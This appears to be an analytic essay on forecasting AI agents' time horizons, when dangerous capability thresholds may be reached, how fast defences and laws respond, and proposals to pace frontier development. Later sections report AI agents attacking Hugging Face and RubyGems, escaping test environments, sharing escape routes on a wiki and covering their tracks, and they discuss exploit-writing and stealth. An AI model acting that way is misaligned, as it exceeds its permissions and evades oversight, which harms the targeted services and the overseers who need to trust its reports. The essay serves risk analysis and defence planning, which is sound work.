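A careful extrapolation can go out of date quickly, as Cotra's forecast for 2026 did. In January, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised this to a median of 24 in case the recent speed-up was real, with an 80th percentile of about 40. Within weeks, METR had measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The model solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours instead.

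GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour working week has since passed the median and reached the 80th percentile. The revised guess may turn out too high, because doubling every 3.6 months from 40 hours in September would give about 80 hours by the end of December. However, the measurements are too rough to distinguish 80 hours from 100.

Cotra also gave a reason to expect the time horizon to stop being a reliable measure of progress. Almost any long project can be split into parts and shared out, so an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size by managing other agents. The horizon could then rise sharply even if underlying progress did not speed up. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since dividing up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

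*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events), the public, AI researchers, company leaders and Todd. Its table includes *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others that many people considered far too aggressive.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
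|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
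| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher in late 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of progress the most, and AI researchers also underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated it. Someone who heard that something would happen in six months and expected it to take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

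Todd blames two mistakes for the slow forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a value halfway between the old and new trends, but the new trend continued. Todd also treated test scores as if they rose by equal amounts over time. On a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a low score can mislead people into thinking that AI won't do well on a test for years.

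These misses are less independent than they look, because the same few models caused nearly all of them and most of the questions concern tasks with answers that a computer can check, where AI has improved most. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now.

Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and in July they raised that figure to about 75%. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, when GPT-5 managed little more than two. In November, the *AI 2027* group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised the forecast again, predicting that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would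 probably arrive in 2027. The most bullish of the group had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed the forecast mainly in response to METR's assessment of Anthropic. That single report, with most of its best evidence redacted, moved the forecast by more than a year, which is a good reason not to rely too heavily on the date.

For checkable technical tasks, about four months is a sensible central value for *d* over the next year or two, because it lies between METR's last two estimates and allows a little for the selection of record-setting models. Three months is a reasonable fast case, and seven months, the old long-run rate, is a reasonable slow one if reinforcement learning or computing power runs into limits. Progress on real work may be slower if Naam is right that OpenAI's internal results fell further behind METR's trend between June and October.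 Four months of data can't establish a trend, for Naam or for METR, but if the gap keeps widening, even a seven-month *d* could overstate the pace of progress on the messy, long-running operations that a robust deployment would require.

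## Working out when the gap closes at a steady pace

If an agent's time horizon is *h* hours and the threshold requires *H* hours, the number of doublings left is log₂(*H*/*h*). Multiplying by the doubling time *d* gives the time needed to close the gap:

*T* = *d* × log₂(*H*/*h*).

An agent with an eighth of the required horizon needs three doublings, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. At four months each, that is a year.

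Nobody knows how many hours of expert work any of the four levels of harm would take, so the calculation needs an assumed value for *H*. One option is a work-month, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* counts as 167 hours. Another is a work-year of about 2,000 hours. A work-month is a plausible size for one carefully prepared attack, and a work-year for a campaign sustained against opposition, but both are guesses.

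### From 16 hours to a work-year

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had the longest horizon, at 16 hours or more. Going from 16 hours to a work-month takes 3.4 doublings, and going from 16 hours to a work-year takes 7.0. The table uses three of METR's estimates of the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Work-month horizon | Work-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 12 months (April 2027) | 25 months (May 2028) |
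| 4.3 months | 15 months (July 2027) | 30 months (October 2028) |
| 7 months | 24 months (April 2028) | 49 months (May 2030) |

In March 2025, METR's original paper projected a work-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Even the latest date in the table is slightly earlier than that range, because horizons grew faster than the old trend for a year. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would have grown from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025 to only four hours by April 2026.

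A commenter on the LessWrong post *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* did a similar calculation in 2025. Using a doubling time of 3.5 months, the commenter estimated that an agent could do a month of coding in 23.8 months, which also points to 2027. The commenter then added a couple of years to reach general AI, so a work-month horizon may be only a step towards the ability in question.

### Checking the forecast against November

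The three doubling times give predicted horizons of about 62, 49 and 32 hours for November, seven months after April. Faisal reports that METR's November update put recent models at about 40 hours, or a working week. That is between the predictions for doubling times of 4.3 and seven months.

But the model behind that figure, GPT-6 Astra, dates from September. The predictions for September, five months after April, are 42, 36 and 26 hours, and the fastest rate fits best. September is the fairer date to use because OpenAI had a stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by the time METR published.

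Neither comparison is a strict test. METR used recent models to estimate the 3.6-month figure, and the starting horizon is very uncertain. Horizons doubled every 2.2 months between April and September if Mythos Preview's true horizon was 8.5 hours, the bottom of its interval, but didn't grow if it was 55 hours, the top. The check would have revealed a complete stall at 16 hours, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish a four-month doubling time from a six-month one.

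Restarting the calculation from 40 hours in September changes the dates very little. Both dates move about a month earlier at 4.3 months per doubling, and four or five months earlier at seven months per doubling. A work-month horizon is then four to 11 months away from December 2026, and a work-year horizon is 17 to 37 months away.

### What an error in the gap costs

Suppose the threshold requires ten times as many hours as assumed. That adds only 3.3 doublings, so AI agents would reach it 12 months later at the fastest rate, 14 at the middle one and 23 at the slowest. ErnestScribbler found that METR's horizons might be off by a factor of 2.3, which would add about five months at the middle rate. To argue that the threshold is ten years away at that rate, someone would have to show that the gap is 28 doublings, a factor of more than 200 million.

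This is why the shortfall on real work delays the date less than its size suggests. Naam estimates that the best model's 80% horizon on METR's scale was 26.7 hours in September, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its internal work. Part of that ratio comes from comparing different models, and Naam's matched comparison gives 33. But even a factor of 133 is only 7.1 doublings, which would take two and a half years at 4.3 months each.

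The calculation holds only if horizons on real work also double every few months, and Naam thinks they grow more slowly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) allows a rough check, because it gives OpenAI's own figures for the share of research tasks its agents finished without human help.

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
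| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve through the middle of the two bands gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. At that rate the horizon doubles about every five months, or every four if the curve has the same slope in both months. Two points are weak evidence for a trend, and staff may have handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. Still, the 50% horizon on real work doesn't seem to be growing much more slowly than METR's trend, even if the 80% horizon is.

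If the length of real research work that agents can do doubles every five months, starting from two hours in October, it would reach a work-month around May 2029 and a work-year around the end of 2030. These dates are about two years later than those projected from METR's tests with a doubling time of 4.3 months. They are the better guide for a harm that depends on messy work.

An error in the doubling time is more serious, because it applies to every doubling. If the doubling time is seven months instead of 3.6, the work-month date comes a year later and the work-year date two years later. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) describes one way the doubling time could lengthen. In its model, the horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and algorithms improve with the computing power spent on experiments. If the horizon rises as a power of effective compute,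 its growth rate is eventually proportional to the growth rate of research computing power. Halving the growth rate of research computing power would then eventually lengthen a doubling time of 3.6 months to 7.2.

The later a slowdown starts, the less it delays agents' progress. The post *METR Time Horizons* sketched a return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026. If horizons double every 3.6 months until December and every seven months after that, agents reach a horizon of one work-month 16 months after April, instead of 12 without a slowdown, and one work-year after 41 months instead of 25.

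### Growth that levels off

No exponential lasts forever, but this one only has to last until agents reach the threshold. Under logistic growth, the horizon rises almost exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling *K*:

*h*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + *A* × 2^(−*t*/*d*)), where *A* = *K*/*h*(0) − 1.

The growth rate at any moment is the original rate multiplied by 1 − *h*/*K*, where *h* is the horizon and *K* is the ceiling. The rate stays close to the original while the horizon is a small fraction of the ceiling, and falls to half the original when the horizon reaches half the ceiling.

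Suppose the ceiling is *c* times the required horizon. Setting *h* equal to *K*/*c* and comparing the result with unlimited growth shows that the crossing comes later by about

*d* × log₂(*c* / (*c* − 1)).

If the ceiling is twice the required level, *c*/(*c* − 1) is 2 and the delay is one doubling time. A ceiling ten times the required level delays the crossing by less than three weeks at *d* = 4.3 months. The delay is long only if the ceiling is just above the required level. The next table starts from 16 hours and uses *d* = 4.3 months for the exponential and logistic cases.

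| Growth | Work-month | Work-year |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 15 months | 30 months |
| Logistic, ceiling at twice the required horizon | 19 months | 34 months |
| Logistic, ceiling 10% above the required horizon | 29 months | 45 months |
| Linear, 14 hours a year | 11 years | about 140 years |
| Ceiling below the required horizon | Never | Never |

Early data would give little warning of a ceiling. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that a logistic path departs substantially from an exponential as it approaches its inflection point, where the number of hours gained each month stops rising. If the ceiling is twice the required level, the inflection point is exactly at that level, so a clear slowdown would appear in the data at about the time agents became dangerous.

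### What would break the argument

The gap would never close if capabilities hit a ceiling below the threshold, and there is a serious argument for such a ceiling. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models up to November 2025. They put the inflection point at 6 June 2025 and thought it plausible that capabilities would soon level off.

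A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR estimated o3's time horizon at about an hour and a half in April 2025 and GPT-5's at about two and a quarter hours in August, so the paper's fitted curve must have had a ceiling of around four hours. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart, with a horizon of about 12 hours on the corrected figures. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about ten times the curve's ceiling. The fit went wrong partly because it minimised errors in hours rather than in the logarithm of hours, so the few newest models largely determined the curve.

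Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which capability is the product of two technologies that each level off. One is the base model, and the other is reasoning, which companies began to train explicitly with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. They proved that when several such technologies arrive at intervals, their product grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each matures, and stops growing once the last has matured. They estimated that gains from base models passed their inflection point in November 2024 and that gains from reasoning would do so in June 2026, after which progress would need another breakthrough.

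METR's November figures show no levelling off, so the predicted date was wrong, but the general point still holds. A series of separate inventions can look like a smooth exponential, and nothing guarantees that the next one will arrive. The researchers themselves called continued exponential growth plausible and said that data alone can't settle the question. The argument from steady progress needs that growth to last another one to four years, depending on the rate and the target. That might take one or two more such inventions, or none if existing methods can still be improved enough.

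The argument would fail if growth were linear, even if progress never hit a ceiling. The best horizon rose from about two hours in April 2025 to 16 in April 2026. If it kept rising by 14 hours a year, it would reach a work-month in 2037 and a work-year in the 2160s. But METR found a horizon of about 40 hours by September 2026, when a linear trend would have given only 22.

Growth could still become linear later. If each extra hour of task length, rather than each doubling, added the same amount of difficulty, steady improvement in the models would add hours to the horizon at a steady rate. Nguyen and Fithian advise reading horizons alongside diagnostic plots of the underlying data, especially as new tests include longer tasks, and those plots could show such a change.

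### What a horizon in hours leaves out

The dates so far assume that a 50% success rate is enough. METR notes that some work needs a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating, while some harms need far less than 50%. The table shows when an agent would reach different success rates on a work-month task, assuming the slope of GPT-5's success curve and a doubling time of 4.3 months.

| Success rate on a work-month task | 50% horizon needed | Date |
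|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 11 hours | Before April 2026 |
| 50% | 167 hours | July 2027 |
| 98% | about 20,000 hours | December 2029 |

The dates are more than three and a half years apart for a task of the same length. Both assume the same doubling time, which is reasonable because METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. The 98% figure extends the curve far beyond anything METR has tested, and the 10% figure assumes that one slope holds for every model. Still, it is clear enough that tolerating more failures brings the date forward. An attacker who can tolerate nine failures in ten may already have what a month-long technical operation requires, while agents that must almost never fail need years more progress.

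Dangerous work may also divide into shorter tasks that many agents do in parallel. Cotra observes that a month-long project can be split up fairly well, unlike an eight-hour job. Agents have already written a C compiler from a very precise specification, which would take a person weeks or months. Cotra thinks their time horizon on such tasks was above a hundred hours by March.

If the longest indivisible part of a work-year operation takes 80 hours, agents need only 2.3 doublings from 16 hours to reach it, compared with 7.0 for a task lasting the full work-year. At 4.3 months per doubling, they would be able to complete that part half the time by February 2027, and the full-length task by October 2028.

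A 50% success rate isn't enough if every part has to work on the first try. A 2,000-hour operation has 25 parts of 80 hours each, and the chance that all of them succeed is about one in 34 million. Splitting the work helps mainly where agents can check each part and redo the failures, as they can when writing an attack tool or testing whether a login works. It helps much less where a failure exposes the operation. Dividing the work also takes time. If it takes two months for a six-month project, as Cotra suggested it might, splitting reduces the required horizon only threefold, and the gap closes about seven months sooner.

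The formula also applies only to an ability that is growing. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but nobody has measured a doubling time for stealth, so a harm that depends on staying hidden could be much further off than any date given here.

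## Comparing that time with how long defences take

The speed of progress matters even if AI levels off soon after reaching the threshold. It determines how long defenders have between the first clear warning and the day when anyone can use the dangerous capability. Suppose the warning comes *k* doublings before the threshold, each doubling takes *d* months, and open-weight models trail the frontier by *L* months. The time between the warning and wide availability is then

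*k* × *d* + *L*.

With three doublings to go and a six-month delay, defenders have 18 months if each doubling takes four months, and 27 months if each takes seven. A ceiling on capability above the threshold wouldn't change either figure. It would help defenders catch up afterwards, because attackers would stop improving, but the capability would already be widespread by then.

Agents inside an AI company may already run on the frontier model, so the open-weight delay gives no protection against them. Defences against a rogue deployment there have to be ready within *k* × *d* months, which is a year in the example with four-month doublings.

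### Response times and doubling times

The table converts some response times into doublings, assuming one every four months, the central estimate for checkable technical tasks. Horizons grew more slowly than that during part of the two longest periods, so the last column shows how many doublings would occur at today's rate rather than the actual number.

| Defence | Time taken | Doublings in that time |
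|---|---|---|
| Forcing a restart so that a Windows repair takes effect | 11 days | 0.1 |
| Releasing a Firefox repair whose code is already public | 19 days (median) | 0.2 |
| Repairing a reported flaw before its finder publishes it | Up to 90 days | 0.7 |
| Building AISI's hardest cyber range | 5 months | 1.3 |
| Replacing METR's nearly saturated task set | Almost 9 months | 2.2 |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement over general-purpose models | 5 years 3 months | 16 |
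| Choosing the first post-quantum encryption standards | 7 years 8 months | 23 |

Software companies can repair a flaw well within one doubling, but attackers now need only hours to exploit it. When a company publishes a repair, anyone can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then attack computers that haven't installed the update. This used to take specialists a long time. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

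Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine. In about 12 hours, it wrote working attack code for eight of the flaws they fixed. The first attack took less than an hour, and Firefox users would have waited another 18 days for the fixed version. The model also worked on 21 Windows flaws without source code and built eight attacks that gave full control of the machine, at about $2,000 each.

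Xiao and colleagues tested Firefox's engine outside the full browser, and a real attacker would also have to find targets and avoid detection. Even so, real attacks can come quickly. Digital Today reports that attackers used a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after it was disclosed, and a flaw in another program, Marimo, in under ten hours, though those attackers may not have used AI.

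Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. That cuts the average wait for the next update from about two weeks to half a week, which is still far longer than an hour. Many organisations can't move that fast. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that they often have to test a repair in case it crashes their systems, and that many repairs require downtime. Factories and hospitals may have to wait for a fixed maintenance period.

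Researchers usually give a company 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security expert Himanshu Anand argues that this custom rests on outdated assumptions, including that whoever reports a flaw is probably the only person who has found it. If several people have AI models searching the same code, waiting 90 days may help attackers more than users.

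Safety tests take longer to replace. METR needed about nine months, and if agents' horizons double every four months, they grow nearly fivefold in that time. A new test therefore needs tasks five times as long as today's agents can manage just to match the agents available at its release, and even longer tasks to remain useful for a year.

Laws take even longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and the proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate such models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

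The enforcement powers took effect 12 days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. If Europe had started work on its law only after the attack and taken just as long, nobody could have enforced it until late 2031.

Encryption is another case where an early start helped. A large quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects the internet, so in 2016 the US standards agency, NIST, asked researchers to propose replacements. It published the first standards in August 2024, and the US government aimed to complete the switch by 2035. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use. The companies saw no immediate threat to the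 public, and the weaknesses don't affect the new standards. Both companies brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027. NIST's replacements were developed because of quantum computers, not AI, but they were ready when AI made them more urgent.

### How soon a frontier capability spreads

Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best public closed models overall. In cybersecurity, the lag was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The leading open-weight model on that measure was GLM-5.3, from another Chinese company, Z.ai.

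In July, AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier, a delay it regards as "preparation time" for defenders. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 four months behind on short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on a simulated network. For most of 2025 the delay had been six to ten months. A full attempt at the network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models it matched.

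The true delay may be longer than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train towards public tests, even by accident, which can make the gap look smaller. AISI warned that past delays are not a guide to how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview made in April. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

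But at least one dangerous ability has spread about as fast as expected from the cybersecurity delay. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks for six releases, before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. That was less than five months after Anthropic published its similar experiment and between six and seven months after Mythos Preview appeared. This shows that restricting access to Mythos Preview kept this kind of attack out of general use for months rather than years. The two experiments differed, so their results don't establish that the models are equally good.

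Open-weight models are also easier to misuse. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

If the six-to-seven-month delay holds, an open-weight model will match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability around March or April 2027. An organisation that needs a year to replace its outdated systems should already have started.

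Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) about a much worse attack. He wrote that in six to twelve months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Counting from September 2026, his range runs from March to September 2027, and open-weight models could follow between September 2027 and April 2028. Amodei gives no calculation, and the evidence on stealth and persistence makes the early end of his range look too soon. Still, six to twelve months is only one and a half to three doublings, and less time than the EU took to write its law.

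### Whether gradual progress is safer

A sudden jump of ten doublings would leave no time to learn from weaker systems. With gradual progress, agents start causing trouble while they are still bad at it, as in July, when they broke into a company but did little damage. Researchers can also study models that resemble the dangerous ones to come. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models then couldn't deceive people or carry out attacks to any significant degree, so they offered little to study.

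Defenders also get the same tools as attackers, often sooner. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a future in which organisations use AI agents to find and repair flaws in the software they run, without waiting for its maker. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used an open-weight model to defend itself. If repairs become as quick and cheap as attacks, defenders could eventually be better off than they are now, because attackers have to find a new flaw each time one is repaired.

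These advantages depend on people acting in time, but people may not recognise a warning when they see one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that in May METR documented 44 cases of misbehaviour, including escapes from test environments and attempts to cover tracks. Few people outside the field paid attention. During the same weeks, OpenAI's agents made roughly 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki, where they shared answers and ways out of their test environments. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that independent researchers revealed this only in September. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had also attacked the software service RubyGems, two months before the Hugging Face incident, but maintained that they had carried out only "benign tasks" there. Each of these events had an innocent explanation, so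 none forced anyone to act.

Small steps also let people reasonably argue at every release that the new model is hardly more dangerous than the last one, which caused no disaster. Yet nine releases that each lengthen agents' time horizon by 26% lengthen it eightfold in total. The obvious answer is to fix a threshold in advance, but AI companies still judge for themselves whether they have crossed their own thresholds.

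What happened after July partly supports both sides. Companies reacted within weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold, and Anthropic searched its old tests and found breaches it had missed. In September OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models after another agent escaped from a test environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this pause came "at a real competitive cost".

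Governments and the wider industry mostly asked questions and made promises. Thirty House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions in August, and Representative Greg Casar called the answers insufficient. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence, but it has not become law. More than 100 companies signed a non-binding call for joint defence against AI-driven cyberattacks.

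OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In the four and a half months since OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack, agents' time horizons have probably doubled about once, and agents have begun to reliably beat AISI's hardest cyber range, which none had beaten before. Hanson was right to expect concrete signs of trouble before it was too late to act. His doubts about preparing in advance look weaker, because the defences that needed new laws or agreements between rivals have barely begun in that time.

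Gradual progress is therefore safer than a jump of the same size, but mainly because it allows time for defences that take less than a doubling or two to put in place, or that somebody started years earlier. It also helps only if the next warning is as mild as the last, because an incident serious enough to make governments act quickly might itself be the catastrophe.

### Proposals to change the rate

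If defences can't be made faster, developers could try to lengthen *d*. With three doublings to go, stretching each one from four months to eight gives defenders an extra year. Amodei believes an extra year or two spent making AI systems safer could greatly reduce the risk.

A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) therefore compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, where each side would be better off if both held back but neither dares to do so alone. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published a week after OpenAI's admission, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies tried to escape this dilemma by asking the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to control the speed of automated AI research. The signers include Amodei and the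 chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

The lab employees who signed the open letter did not ask for a slowdown now. thezvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that this is why so many people could sign, including some who doubt that a slowdown will ever be necessary. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, considered the wording far too soft because it refers to "emerging risks" without mentioning that AI might wipe out humanity. But the modest request has a practical advantage, because ways to check what rival companies and countries are training could take years to develop, so somebody has to start before there is agreement on using them.

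In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making future models more capable. Amodei proposes a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

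*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much time these measures would gain, using a model built by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.

| Measure | Median delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait after every frontier model | About 2 weeks | AI that can fully automate AI research |
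| 60-to-90-day wait after every model improvement | About 2 months | AI that can fully automate AI research |

The six-week delay gains so little because Anthropic's other research continues, and the company will start the run in January with better methods than it had in November. The two or three days gained are about 2% of a four-month doubling. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the gain, and all the estimates are very uncertain, but even five times the gain would make little difference to the time left. The delay may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to repair a serious security weakness.

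The 14-day wait also has critics. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who offers to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Lifland views the wait more favourably because it gives a company practice at a method it could later extend.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, propose that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to track capability.

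Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Perplexity is also a poor measure of the danger. Reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without improving its perplexity, as it did with o3, so a limit on perplexity could leave a company free to make its agents much better at hacking.

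Other proposals go much further. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan by the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring more transparency and spreading power across more companies and countries. Lifland now wants AI companies to pause research as soon as possible while the US tries to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

### The case against slowing down

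Amodei wants slower progress but calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". One reason is that a pause would delay or prevent AI's benefits. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, many people would die because of even a one-year delay, and anyone proposing one has to weigh those deaths against the reduction in risk.

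His other reason is that authoritarian governments might build powerful AI first. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail by three to seven months. If that is roughly the American lead, a one-year US pause would use it up, provided Chinese developers kept their present pace. They might slow down, because followers learn a great deal from the leader's published methods and its models' output. Lifland accepts that the lead is short but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, which no country can risk alone, so the US has to seek an agreement with China.

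Progress can also build up during a pause. If companies keep buying chips and testing ideas, they may make several doublings' worth of gains soon after the pause ends, and defenders would face the sudden jump that gradual progress was supposed to avoid. Something similar may already have happened by accident at OpenAI, where pretraining improved very quickly in 2026 after two slow years. A slowdown that also limits research would reduce this danger, but it would be harder to verify and would hold back research on defences.

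Some opponents distrust the people asking for a slowdown. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that investors see the campaign as an attempt by the leading companies to have regulators protect them from competition, or as a threat to open-source developers. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei about the danger but thinks the industry can't be trusted to restrain itself. Outside evaluators inside AI companies would resemble bank supervisors, as Amodei suggests, only if a government could impose serious penalties based on their findings.

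Ilya Sutskever, chief executive of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, signed the July letter but warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse". That risk is greatest if one country pauses for a long time, because it could lose its lead and the advances held back during the pause could then arrive all at once. The risk is much smaller for the tools the signatories requested, because developing a way to verify an agreement doesn't commit anyone to a slowdown.

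## Allowing for AI that speeds up AI research

The steady-pace dates depend on the doubling time *d* staying constant. If AI takes over part of the work of improving AI, *d* could shrink once and then stay constant. It could also keep shrinking with every improvement, which an unbounded takeoff requires. People call both cases recursive self-improvement. In a July note, METR (2026) explains that writers define the term differently. Some apply it to any feedback from a model's abilities to better models, which has already begun. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself without human help.

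### When each improvement speeds up the next

Economists often model research as a contest between effort, which drives progress, and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this model to AI. With the symbols slightly rearranged, their equation is

growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *R*^*λ* / *A*^*δ*.

*A* is software quality, meaning how much a company can get out of a given amount of computing power. *R* is research effort, and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra effort helps. It is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent *δ* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

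While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. Progress settles into ordinary exponential growth at *λ*/*δ* times the growth rate of effort, the rate at which the extra researchers just make up for the rising difficulty.

Once AI can replace the researchers, effort depends on the software. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. *R* then rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *δ*). The table shows the results if the first doubling of software quality takes four months.

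| Returns to effort | Tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| *λ* exceeds *δ* by 0.2 | 1.1 months | 23 months |
| *λ* equals *δ* | 4 months | 40 months |
| *λ* is 0.2 below *δ* | 14 months | 81 months |

In the first row, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that software quality would become infinite after 31 months, so the equation must stop applying before then. Good took this case for granted in his argument about ultraintelligent machines. In the last row, progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

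Forethought, a research organisation, tried to find out which row is right by comparing the growth of software quality with the growth in the number of human researchers. Software quality has probably grown faster, which in this model means *λ* is larger than *δ*. Forethought concluded that the first systems able to fully automate AI development could build far more advanced ones within months, even with fixed computing power.

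The comparison probably overstates the researchers' contribution, because companies were also giving them far more computing power. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that the computation used in leading training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. If some of the software gains came from bigger experiments, the returns to human effort are lower than Forethought's method implies. Whitfill and Wu cite earlier work by Erdil and colleagues, who thought returns might be high enough for an intelligence explosion but found mixed evidence.

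### The limit set by experiments

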